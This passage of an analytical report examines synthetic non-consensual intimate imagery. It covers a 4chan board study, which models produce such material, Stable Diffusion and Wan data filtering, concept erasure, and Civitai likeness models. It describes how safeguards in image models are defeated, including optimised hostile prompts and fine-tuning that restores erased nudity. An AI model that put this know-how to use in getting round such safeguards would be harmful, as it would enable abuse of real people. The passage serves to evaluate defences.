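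Cui and colleagues downloaded 3,661 archived threads over 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. The threads contained 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files. Many of the files were source photographs, memes or real pornography, so the researchers built a series of filters to find the synthetic sexual material.

| Step | Tool | Yield | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard non-sexual images | Public nudity classifier | Sexual images only | No figure for this board |
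| Find fully synthetic images | Commercial AI-image detector | 13,539 images | No figure for this board |
| Find real photographs with the clothes edited away | The researchers' own classifier | 2,363 images | None on 42 test images |
| Count videos | No filter | 8,203 videos | Under 2% wrong in a sample of 200 |
| Separate celebrities from others | Google's Gemini, run twice | 55.8% not celebrities | 12% wrong on 100 images |
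| Find requests | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 16,876 posts | 5% wrong on 200 posts |

The total came to 24,105 synthetic items, of which 15,902 were images and 8,203 were videos.

The video count is probably the most accurate. The figure for undressing edits is less certain than the perfect test result suggests, because a true error rate of about 7% could still produce no errors in 42 pictures. The researchers also apparently used those 42 pictures to decide when to stop training, which makes the result look better than it should. For fully synthetic images, they accepted anything the detector scored above 0.5, but Hive, the company that sells the detector, recommends a threshold of 0.9 in its documentation, *Image and Video Detection*. The lower threshold may have let in some real photographs.

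The pipeline doesn't check whether the person in an image is real, so an image of an invented woman would pass every filter and count as a non-celebrity target. Such images are probably uncommon on a board where people ask for pictures of particular women, but they inflate the total somewhat.

### Who appears in the images

Non-celebrities made up 53.5% of the targets in images and 60.3% in videos. The researchers defined celebrities broadly, including any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

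A 12% error rate matters a lot for a figure so close to half. If all the errors ran in one direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. The low side seems likelier to me than the high one would to a casual reader of the headline figure,

 because the researchers told Gemini to name a celebrity only when it was very confident, and minor influencers are hard to recognise. Other evidence does point to private individuals, though. They were the targets of 74.75% of the requests, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who labelled their sample by hand, found that most requests seemed to concern girlfriends, wives, coworkers, classmates and other private people.

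Cui and colleagues compare their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the abuse has shifted from public figures to ordinary people. This is plausible now that one photograph is enough to make an image, but the comparison is weak evidence because the best-studied earlier site allowed only celebrity targets. Much of the difference may come from the sites' different rules.

Celebrity images were also far more concentrated on a small number of people. The researchers identified 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. Private individuals each appeared in only a few items, which rarely left the original thread, so a victim is unlikely to see the picture, let alone report it.

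### Who makes them

Most people on the board ask for images they cannot make themselves. Cui and colleagues matched 22.6% of the requests to a synthetic item in the same thread, mainly by comparing faces. The share of requests that were answered may be higher, since the software misses obscured faces, but the matching could also count items posted before a request as answers to it.

The researchers found 61 makers who posted at least five items each under a name. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.7% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, and the top ten posted almost two-thirds of the group's output. These figures support the claim that a few people make a large amount of the material, but not that they make most of it. About 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the other 79% of the material came from dozens of people or thousands.

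The named makers also influenced what others asked for. They had started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific maker opened new threads. Six of the top ten makers set rules about whom they would depict. One accepted requests only for Asian women who were not celebrities, and another favoured requests that included the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking. Some advertised paid commissions elsewhere, but makers also gain status. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, counted 777 mentions of "wizard" or "wiz", the community's term for a skilled maker, in 7,616 posts on 4chan.

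Seventeen of the 61 gave technical advice, which may help new makers replace those who leave. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied a different 4chan board from June to November 2025 and identified 71 named users who started posting synthetic images after taking part in other ways. Forty of them had previously interacted with someone who offered instruction. This shows that help was available to newcomers, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that the instruction led them to make images.

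### How a detector names the model

Image generators leave faint patterns in texture and fine detail, and a classifier trained on many pictures from each generator can learn to tell the generators apart. Hive trained its detector on millions of synthetic and human-made images. The detector gives one set of scores for whether the whole image is AI-generated and another for its likely source. The source scores cover dozens of labels, such as "flux", "wan" and "grok", and add up to 1.

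Cui and colleagues assigned each fully synthetic image to the label with the highest score, so an image that scored 0.35 for one model and 0.30 for another would count only towards the first. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and took a majority vote. They do not report testing how often the source labels were right. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* lists an "inconclusive" label that is no longer used and always scores zero, but the detector can still return "other image generators" or "none".

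The researchers left the 2,363 undressing edits out of this analysis. These edits keep the face and background of a real photograph and replace only the clothed area. The detector is designed for entirely synthetic images, so it often classifies these edits as real and can't reliably identify their source.

Of the fully synthetic images, 42.4% came from the Stable Diffusion family, which includes SDXL, and 15.3% from Flux, by the German company Black Forest Labs. Of the videos, 66.5% came from Wan, by the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7.3% from Tencent's Hunyuan. All four families include open-weight models. Wan produced most of the videos even though Alibaba says it filtered inappropriate content out of the training data.

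Other evidence fits this ranking. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight video models on the model-sharing site Civitai and found that Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos in its sample and Hunyuan for 5%. It left out hosted models and covered sexual videos of any kind, so it supports the order of the two models but not their share of all synthetic NCII. *Abusing Athletes*, a report by López G. for the research firm Graphika, describes 4chan users targeting Olympic athletes during the 2026 Winter Games, within the 4chan study's 41 days. They used LoRA files with unmoderated models on their own computers.

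The choice of model also depended on whether the target was a celebrity. SDXL produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but 18.2% of the non-celebrity images, probably because people share many LoRA files for particular celebrities. Wan produced 61.0% of the celebrity videos and 70.7% of the non-celebrity videos. It can animate a single photograph, so a maker needs no LoRA file for the person shown. Removing celebrity LoRA files would therefore do little to protect a classmate whose photograph someone feeds into Wan.

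### How much could hosted models prevent?

The study makes it possible to put a rough upper limit on what refusals could achieve on this board. The four families account for this many items:

Images: (0.424 + 0.153) × 13,539 ≈ 7,812

Videos: (0.665 + 0.073) × 8,203 ≈ 6,054

Together they make up 13,866 of the 21,742 items with a source label, or about 64%. Suppose that everything else came from hosted models, that those models refused every request, and that nobody who met a refusal found another tool. In the formula, s is then 0.36, e is 1 and d is 0:

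reduction = 0.36 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 36%

The same calculation gives 42% for images and 26% for videos. Several of its assumptions could be wrong, and some errors would make the result too high while others would make it too low.

| Change in assumptions | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| All Flux images came from hosted versions | 46% |
| All undressing edits came from hosted models, and the total includes them | 42% |
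| Half of the unnamed remainder came from other open-weight models | 18% |
| Half of the blocked users succeeded elsewhere | 18% |

Black Forest Labs offers some versions of Flux only as a hosted service, and Hive's label does not separate them from the downloadable ones. But Flux was the base for 29.5% of the add-on models shared on the board, which suggests that many users ran downloadable versions. Wan poses a similar problem because Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 but kept versions 2.5 to 2.7 on its own servers, according to the newsletter AI Central. For every 10% of the Wan videos that came from a hosted version, the limit would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

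Labelling errors could raise or lower the limit. If the detector mislabelled a tenth of the items from the four families as something else, and a tenth of the other items as one of the four, the families' true share would be about 67% and the limit would fall to 33%. If the detector mostly mistook hosted models for open ones, the limit would rise.

The unnamed remainder almost certainly includes other open-weight models. Hive has labels for LTX, Mochi and CogVideo, whose weights anyone can download. Cui and colleagues found links to Grok and Meta AI on the board, but saw people getting around the restrictions of general-purpose services in only a few cases. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok accounted for 12.9% of mentions of models and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. Mentions are a poor measure of output, since people may discuss a tool because it refuses their requests,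 but they suggest that hosted models matter even here.

Displacement is likely to be high on this board, because someone whose chatbot refuses can post the photograph and ask a person with an open-weight model to make the image. López G. found that 4chan users had already changed their methods in response to stricter moderation on mainstream models. A realistic estimate of the reduction from better refusals on the board is therefore well below 36%, perhaps below 18%.

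### Beyond the board

These shares do not apply to synthetic NCII as a whole. The board attracts people who can run a model themselves and others who want to use their skills. On the other 4chan board, about 90% of reactions to shared LoRA files were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudify products were negative. On Reddit, which had a different audience, Medeiros and colleagues found promotion for 54 commercial nudify apps, which require little skill.

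X users turned to Grok, a hosted model, because it was already available on the platform. On an average day in early January, Grok posted about eight times as many sexualised images of women as the total number of synthetic items the 4chan study found in six weeks, although the Grok count includes bikini pictures. Paying customers go to nudify websites, and the sites ISD mapped received over 40 million unique visitors a month. An overall estimate would have to weight each of these settings by the number of images it produces, and nobody has those numbers.

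The source label also doesn't show where the model was running. A Wan video on 4chan may come from someone's home computer or from a website that charges for each clip. Fortune (2023) linked the rise of undressing apps to the release of open-source diffusion models, and Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which modified open-weight models power such apps.

However, the operators of these apps depend on other companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Those companies can cut off a site regardless of which model it runs, and a payment firm can stop handling its sales. Neither step would stop someone who has already downloaded the same model and runs it on a home computer.

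## Stable Diffusion and Wan: safeguards inside models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded a model, the only safeguards that still work are those its developer built into the weights before release. The London company Stability AI changed its treatment of sexual content several times within a year in Stable Diffusion, its family of open-weight image generators. These changes offer a rare chance to see how much such safeguards matter.

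### Three policies in eleven months

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, with a licence that set terms of use and an output filter that checked each finished picture for sexual content. The filter was a separate component on the user's own computer, so anyone could remove it. OpenAI had released a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier, but kept it on its own servers, filtered its training data and screened both prompts and pictures. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make synthetic NCII on a large scale, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion 1 became the standard tools for it.

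For version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual pictures from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to protect children: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual material.) A classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1. That cut-off removes many pictures that the classifier rates as probably harmless. Microsoft, which offers the model in its catalogue, calls the setting "conservative".

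Some users complained of censorship. Version 2.1 had a much looser filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* lists 55,000 further training steps at the old cut-off and then 155,000 at 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier rates as almost certainly sexual. A variant of 2.1 for smaller pictures had 220,000 extra steps at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. The next major model, SDXL, came out in July 2023, and its technical report does not specify how much sexual content the training data contained.

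Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned models that users had built on each generation and shared on Civitai.

| Version | First released | Treatment of sexual content | Sexual models on Civitai | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | In the training data; removable output filter | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered at 0.1, later at 0.98 | 186 | 20 |
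| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

### Why users stayed with version 1

Kamachee and colleagues call the data filter an empirical success. Users built 186 times as many sexual models on 1.x as on 2.x (37,075 against 199), but most of that gap arose because hardly anyone built on 2.x for any purpose. The ratios in the last column imply about 75,700 non-sexual models for 1.x and about 930 for 2.x, a factor of 81. The number of sexual models per non-sexual one fell by a factor of only about two and a half.

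The filter may have caused some of that general unpopularity, if the people who wanted sexual pictures also made many of the other models. But Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image network can use, at the same time. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had learned from "loads of celebrities and artists", in Mostaque's words, and the new one had not. Prompts that named a popular artist stopped working, which annoyed people who had no interest in nudity. The loss of celebrity names would also have made the model less useful for synthetic NCII, even without the filter. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture and taste may have contributed.

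A direct test of the models' output gives a more modest result than the download site. For *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, though many contain no sexual words. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so the strict filter in version 2.0 only about halved the count.

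The filter also probably did not reduce abuse. People still had version 1 on their computers, so they didn't need version 2.0 to make sexual pictures, and SDXL gave them a better starting point eight months later. In the formula for comparing controls, the filter may have blocked a good share of attempts on version 2.0, but displacement must have been close to total.

### What filtering the training data can and cannot remove

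To filter training data, a developer runs a classifier over every image, deletes those that score above a cut-off and trains the model on the rest. But the classifier will miss some images, and a model can combine things it learned separately, such as an astronaut and a horse.

Filters can miss illegal images in training data, as they did in LAION-5B, the collection of five billion captioned web images behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion. The nonprofit LAION introduced it in March 2022. Its curators had searched for CSAM by hash matching and by keywords, and they gave each image the safety score that Stability AI later used, but a researcher still found CSAM in the collection in December 2023. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, which did not change the models that many developers had already trained on the original. Ding and colleagues write that researchers have also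 found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known CSAM in other general-purpose collections, including ImageNet.

The second weakness would remain even if developers removed every abusive image, because a model that has learned what children look like and what adult nudity looks like may be able to combine them. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend that developers keep images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Mostaque presented the same choice between removing children and removing sexual content, and he removed the sexual content. Removing sexual content also gives adults some protection, which removing only the images of children does not.

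Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the effect of removing images of children from training data. They trained Stable Diffusion 1-type models from scratch on two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without the images that a detector had flagged as showing a child. For legal and ethical reasons, they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material, and human raters judged the results.

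The best of more than 20 detection methods found 93.9% of the pictures of children. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any, so a developer who used it would discard a great deal of innocent material. If 7% of a two-billion-image dataset showed children, the number of missed images would be:

2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × (1 − 0.939) ≈ 8.5 million

The pictures that the filter missed were enough for the models to learn from. With either dataset, at most 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of at least one picture of a child wearing glasses, so more than one attempt in five succeeded. Filtering did make the children look seven to eight years older than those from the unfiltered models, but fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. When the researchers adapted the models to the likeness of a particular real person, filtering made no significant difference to whether raters recognised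 that person. This is probably the study's most discouraging result for synthetic NCII, which by definition shows someone identifiable.

Fine-tuning can undo even perfect filtering of training data. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that did not exist when Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could not get the model to draw the character with prompts alone, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

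"None" is a fair summary for a determined person who has the weights. The experiment does not measure how many people would go to the trouble. Glasses are also a much smaller change to a picture than nudity. Commercial developers train on far larger datasets, and Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at that scale.

Filtering also made the models worse at drawing harmless pictures. The models trained without children drew older women when asked for a "mother". Those trained on the larger dataset, which consisted of pictures with faces, had more trouble drawing playgrounds and more often drew women in a painted style. Removing sexual content seems to have similar side effects. Gandikota and colleagues mention users' reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced worse pictures in general, though the new text encoder may explain part of that.

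### Erasing a concept from finished weights

A developer who finds a problem after training must retrain the model to filter its data, and training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of GPU time, according to Gandikota and colleagues. Concept erasure takes far less computing because it starts from the finished model. Their method, ESD, uses no images and needs only the name of the concept and 1,000 short training steps.

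ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with its original weights θ*, and the other has weights θ that training will change. As *FlowErase-RL* writes it, training reduces the average of this quantity over many noisy pictures (*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline for a newer method):

L = ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) − {ε_θ\*(xₜ, t) − η[ε_θ\*(xₜ, c, t) − ε_θ\*(xₜ, t)]}‖²

Here xₜ is a partly noisy picture, t is the noise level and c is the concept, such as the word "nudity". Each ε is a model's estimate of the noise in the picture.

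- ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) is the estimate of the copy in training when the prompt contains the concept.
- ε_θ\*(xₜ, t) is the frozen copy's estimate with no prompt at all.
- The difference in square brackets is the change that the word "nudity" makes to the frozen copy's estimate, and so the direction in which the word pulls the picture.
- The minus sign before η reverses that direction, and η sets how hard to push.
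- The squared length ‖…‖² measures how far the copy in training still is from this reversed target.

Suppose that for one number in the estimate, the frozen model gives 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the word "nudity", so the word adds 0.3. With η = 1 the target becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and with η = 3 it becomes 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. After training, the word "nudity" steers the model away from nude pictures.

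The developer also has to choose which weights to change. Changing the layers that process the prompt works well for an artist's name. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers, because the original model often draws naked people when nobody has asked for them.

On the same 4,703 prompts, the erased model produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, a third as many as version 2.0 with its expensive filter. Stronger erasure (a higher η) removed more nudity but did more damage to other content. With η at 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 7%. With η at 10, it removed 92% of the nudity, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) found a similar trade-off in autoregressive models, a newer kind of generator that builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing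 noise. In one such model, EMU3-Gen, stronger erasure markedly reduced general image quality.

Later tests have contradicted a 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that their method removes a concept permanently, even if a user has the weights. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog. The table shows the share of test prompts that produced nudity before and after fine-tuning, with the range across three common ways of fine-tuning. Software optimised the "hostile" prompts to get past the erasure.

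| Method | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Hostile prompts, before | Hostile prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 34–57% | 76% | 76–91% |
| UCE | 28% | 53–58% | 86% | 89–90% |
| FMN | 52% | 70–83% | 94% | 92–95% |
| SPM | 44% | 52–60% | 92% | 94–96% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 17–30% | 12% | 54–77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 12–14% | 38% | 38–40% |
| SHACE | 2% | 2–6% | 14% | 26–32% |

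The change in Co-Erasing matters most. Before fine-tuning, it looked like one of the two best methods, and a developer who tested the model only at that stage would have had good reason to release it. After fine-tuning, hostile prompts succeeded more than half the time. Someone who fine-tunes such a model to generate pictures of their pet may unintentionally restore its ability to generate nudity.

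The percentages overstate how much explicit nudity the models produced. Li and colleagues used a detector called NudeNet and counted a picture as a failure if it showed any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet also often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, and uses a different evaluator for that reason. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because Li and colleagues used the same detector for both measurements.

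These tests also show that researchers have paid little attention to lawful nudity. One of the "nudity" prompts that Li and colleagues list asks for a female body as painted by Artemisia Gentileschi, the seventeenth-century Italian artist. Another asks for an oil painting of full-body women. The test counts it as a success if the model doesn't produce a nude in either case. To check for side effects, the researchers used captions of everyday scenes, and by that measure most methods did little harm. But everyday scenes contain few naked people, so the check would hardly detect whether a model had lost the ability to illustrate an anatomy textbook or help with a life drawing. None of these studies measured that loss, which is probably large because the methods aim to remove all nudity and have no way to exempt harmless kinds.

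### Making the erasure last

The last two methods in the table are attempts at tamper resistance, which tries to make later fine-tuning fail to restore the erased content. One approach is to simulate the fine-tuning during safety training. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that keep this sum small:

H(θ) + λ · H(A(θ)) + Q(θ)

H measures how readily a model produces the unwanted content, and A(θ) is the same model after simulated fine-tuning. λ sets how much weight the developer gives to that later version, and Q is a penalty for damage to other pictures. ResAlign roughly follows this method. Its failure rate barely changed after fine-tuning in the nudity test, but Li and colleagues point out that it simulates representative kinds of fine-tuning, and a user may choose another kind. When the erased concept was guns, the failure rate on plain prompts rose from 4% to 12% and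 14% under two other fine-tuning methods. The rates in that test move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 prompts, so the rise amounts to four or five pictures.

SHACE, a method by Li and colleagues, limits where in the network a concept is erased. A diffusion model contains many attention heads, small units that link parts of the picture to the words of the prompt. Some heads hardly change during fine-tuning, and in erased models these heads returned closest to their original behaviour. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes its changes elsewhere. When the researchers erased the concept of guns without protecting any heads, fine-tuning raised the failure rate from 0% to 34%. With the 30 heads protected, it rose only to 6%.

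The researchers' explanation is only partly convincing, because on plain prompts, protecting 30 random heads, or even the 30 least stable ones, worked just as well as protecting the stable ones (4% after fine-tuning). The choice of heads did matter for hostile prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads protected and about 40% of the time with either of the other sets.

Fine-tuning on dog photographs tests whether a safeguard breaks by accident, but people who make synthetic NCII want to restore the model's ability to generate nudity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any other method of this type is generally guaranteed to withstand someone who deliberately teaches the model the erased concept again. The best result against deliberate retraining that Kamachee and colleagues cite comes from a 2025 method by Abdalla and others. It withstood up to 2,500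 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, and the model could still learn harmless ones. By comparison, the dog test used 200 steps and Stability AI's further training for version 2.1 took 210,000, although a step in one project can involve far more computation than a step in another.

A safeguard that withstands 2,500 steps of fine-tuning would probably stop a casual user, but it is less clear that it would stop a community, because only one member has to get past it and share the result as a LoRA file.

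### Wan and the missing threshold

Alibaba says it filtered inappropriate content from the training data for its video model Wan, a safeguard that Stable Diffusion 1 lacked. The technical report for Wan 2.1 describes the filtering in one sentence, as "based on computed NSFW scores in all training data". The report gives no cut-off, error rate or count of what the filter removed. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply.

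Wan nevertheless became the main open-weight model for sexual video, as the counts from 4chan and Civitai show. This is partly because it is popular for video in general. In the Civitai sample that Kamachee and colleagues collected, Wan accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos and 94% of the sexual ones. Their other two measures suggest that it is also used disproportionately for sexual video. Wan made up 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of the results for other video models. On Reddit, its shares were 40% and 16%.

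There are three possible explanations: Alibaba may have set the cut-off so high that much sexual material stayed in the training data, its classifier may have failed to recognize much of the sexual material, or the filter may have worked and users then trained the model on such material themselves. Civitai hosts thousands of small add-on files that make video models better at generating sexual content, which supports the last explanation but does not rule out the others. Testing the original, unaltered model would help distinguish between them, but Kamachee and colleagues report no such test, and Alibaba has published none.

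Of the developers of ten popular open-weight video models, only Alibaba said in a technical report that it had filtered sexual content. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had done some filtering. None of the developers mentioned erasure or tamper resistance, or reported testing how their model behaved after fine-tuning. The methods in the previous two sections may therefore never have been tested by real users at this scale.

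Reported safeguards also predict misuse poorly. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no precautions, had 14% of the non-sexual model results on Civitai and its archive but less than 1% of the sexual ones. Wan, whose developer reported a filter, had the largest share of both. Model quality, ease of use and community habits may affect misuse more than a precaution whose effectiveness is unknown.

### Is one unfiltered release enough?

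Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' choices predictably shape misuse, and that a company which releases a capable model without effective filtering contributes to harm it could have reduced. They argue that even an imperfect filter helps, because people must then collect material, learn to fine-tune and pay for computing time before they can use the model for abuse. Many will not bother, particularly as a substantial fraction of perpetrators are teenagers. They compare this with online piracy, where research they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find pirated films. They also argue that early releases set habits, because the first convenient model attracts guides, add-ons and users that carry over to later models.

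The opposing argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag", is that once one capable unfiltered model is released, everyone can get it and no one can recall it. The history of Stable Diffusion supports this fairly well, since people kept version 1 when version 2.0 appeared with a filter. Mostaque himself told critics of the filter that they could put sexual content back by fine-tuning, because adding something to a model is much easier than taking it out. Some also object to the filter on principle. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual image generation, compared the models to an artist's brush, which nobody restricts. Unlike a brush, a model can produce a convincing photograph of a classmate, but the underlying complaint is reasonable. Kamachee and colleagues accept that consensual sexual images require much the same abilities as abusive ones, and that open weights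 have real benefits for research and for spreading power beyond a few companies. They want to make open models safer rather than end them.

The disagreement is largely about who has to do the extra work. In the piracy example, every viewer has to search harder. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can do the fine-tuning and thousands of others can use the result through a shared file or a website. A teenager who uploads a photograph to a nudify website does none of that work. Filtering therefore deters unskilled users only if it also deters the people who supply them, or if sharing the altered files becomes difficult. This seriously weakens the case for filtering but does not defeat it, because suppliers have to repeat the work for each new model, and more work for a worse result means fewer and poorer tools.

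If every leading developer filtered its new models well from now on, the gain for still images would probably be small for years, because the old models would stay in circulation. Stable Diffusion models made over 40% of the fully synthetic images in the 4chan study in early 2026, nearly three years after SDXL came out. Cui and colleagues note that SDXL needs only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Images from these older models are already realistic enough to humiliate someone, so an abuser loses little by continuing to use them.

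Safeguards could achieve more for video, because the technology still has obvious limits. Most of the clips that Cui and colleagues found lasted between five and eight seconds, and Wan 2.1 needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than many users have. If the only models that made longer videos or needed less memory were hard to adapt for sexual content, abusers would have to settle for today's short clips or retrain a newer model, which would be difficult.

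The formula for comparing controls gives a sense of the range. As an invented example, suppose that in three years new open-weight models would otherwise make 60% of all sexual deepfake videos, and that filtering and tamper resistance stopped half of the attempts on them. If 80% of the people stopped in this way went back to an old model, the total would fall by:

0.60 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.80) = 6%

If the old models looked so dated that only 40% went back to them, the reduction would be 18%. The calculation leaves out any benefit from the abuse being shorter or less convincing.

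A better model also gives people a stronger reason to break its safeguards. Few people bothered with Stable Diffusion 2.0 when version 1 met their needs, but Wan was good enough to attract thousands of add-ons despite its filter. Safeguards would therefore have to become harder to undo as models improved. So far, the best methods have mostly been tested on photographs of a dog. Every leading developer would also have to use such safeguards. The main open-weight video models come from several companies in different countries, and if one released an unfiltered model of similar quality, abusers could use that instead.

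## Civitai: a model-sharing site that lost its card processor

Few people who use an open-weight image generator train their own models or add-ons. Most download them from a model-sharing site, where users post them with a description and sample pictures. Hugging Face, the dominant site, hosts AI models of every kind, while Civitai, which opened in 2022, concentrates on pictures and video. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer report in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024.

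LoRA files that each reproduce a specific person's likeness were among the most popular uploads. According to research cited by Cui and colleagues, Stable Diffusion models can produce sexual images from plain prompts but are worse at depicting specific named people. LoRA files make up for this weakness, because anyone who downloads one can load it into a model that other users have adapted for pornography and generate images of the person in any number of scenes, without having a photograph of her.

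The file is hard to moderate because it need not look sexual. Civitai let users post "bounties", requests that paid in a virtual currency called Buzz. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of them from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for a real person's likeness. Of these, 299 had no sample picture that Civitai had rated as adult. Most bounties for real people were for celebrities and influencers, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one for a person with no significant public presence online.

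### Counting the likeness models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to reproduce real people. Nearly all came from one search of Civitai for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". The search returned 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of these models, 80% were LoRA files.

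To compare Civitai with Hugging Face, the researchers also searched both sites for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 reproduced a real person, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Women were the subjects of 96% of these models.

Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Actresses were the most common, followed by musicians, pornographic performers and internet personalities. The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than a thousand models had Instagram tags, and one person depicted in a model with such a tag had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

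Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, although some of the most popular models used about 200. According to one video tutorial, making a file takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. These figures come from uploaders and tutorials, and the researchers did not train or run any models.

For the same reason, the study cannot show how many of the files people used to make sexual images. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the celebrity models, but "nude" and "nsfw" together appeared on fewer than 0.4%. Uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of real people. It did not prohibit models that could make such images, so uploaders could stay within the rules by posting only innocuous sample pictures. People must have used some of the files for parody or fan art, and someone who downloads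 a file may make thousands of pictures with it or none.

The count looks sound. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, or about 15%, were flagged as reproducing a real person. They identified 8,243 different people using language models, which recognise only people with some public record.

A few enthusiasts supplied much of the collection. One user had uploaded 975 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues found, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. Tips can hardly have been the motive, since the whole collection had earned about $1,500, or four cents a model. Recognition seems more likely, as Civitai ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which Wagner and Cetinic criticise as an incentive.

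### May 2025

Payment companies had begun to pressure Civitai by April 2025. That month the site banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people, and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

This did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), dated 20 May, told users they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. An update on 22 May added that the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning". Civitai said it had enough money to last for months and would take cryptocurrency and bank transfers in the meantime.

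Also on 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove all models and images depicting real people, however innocent the content. (404 Media dates the two announcements to 19 and 23 May, one day before and one day after the respective dates on Civitai's own posts.) The rule covered private individuals as well as public figures, and it included fan art of a film character if it showed the actor. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images signed a few days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act.

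According to Civitai's statements, its card processor led to the ban on real people's likenesses only indirectly. The departing processor objected to AI-generated pornography in general. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, told LA Weekly that the company would look for a specialist in high-risk businesses "rather than remove that category". Those specialists would not talk to Civitai unless it banned likenesses of real people, so it gave up the likeness models to keep the pornography.

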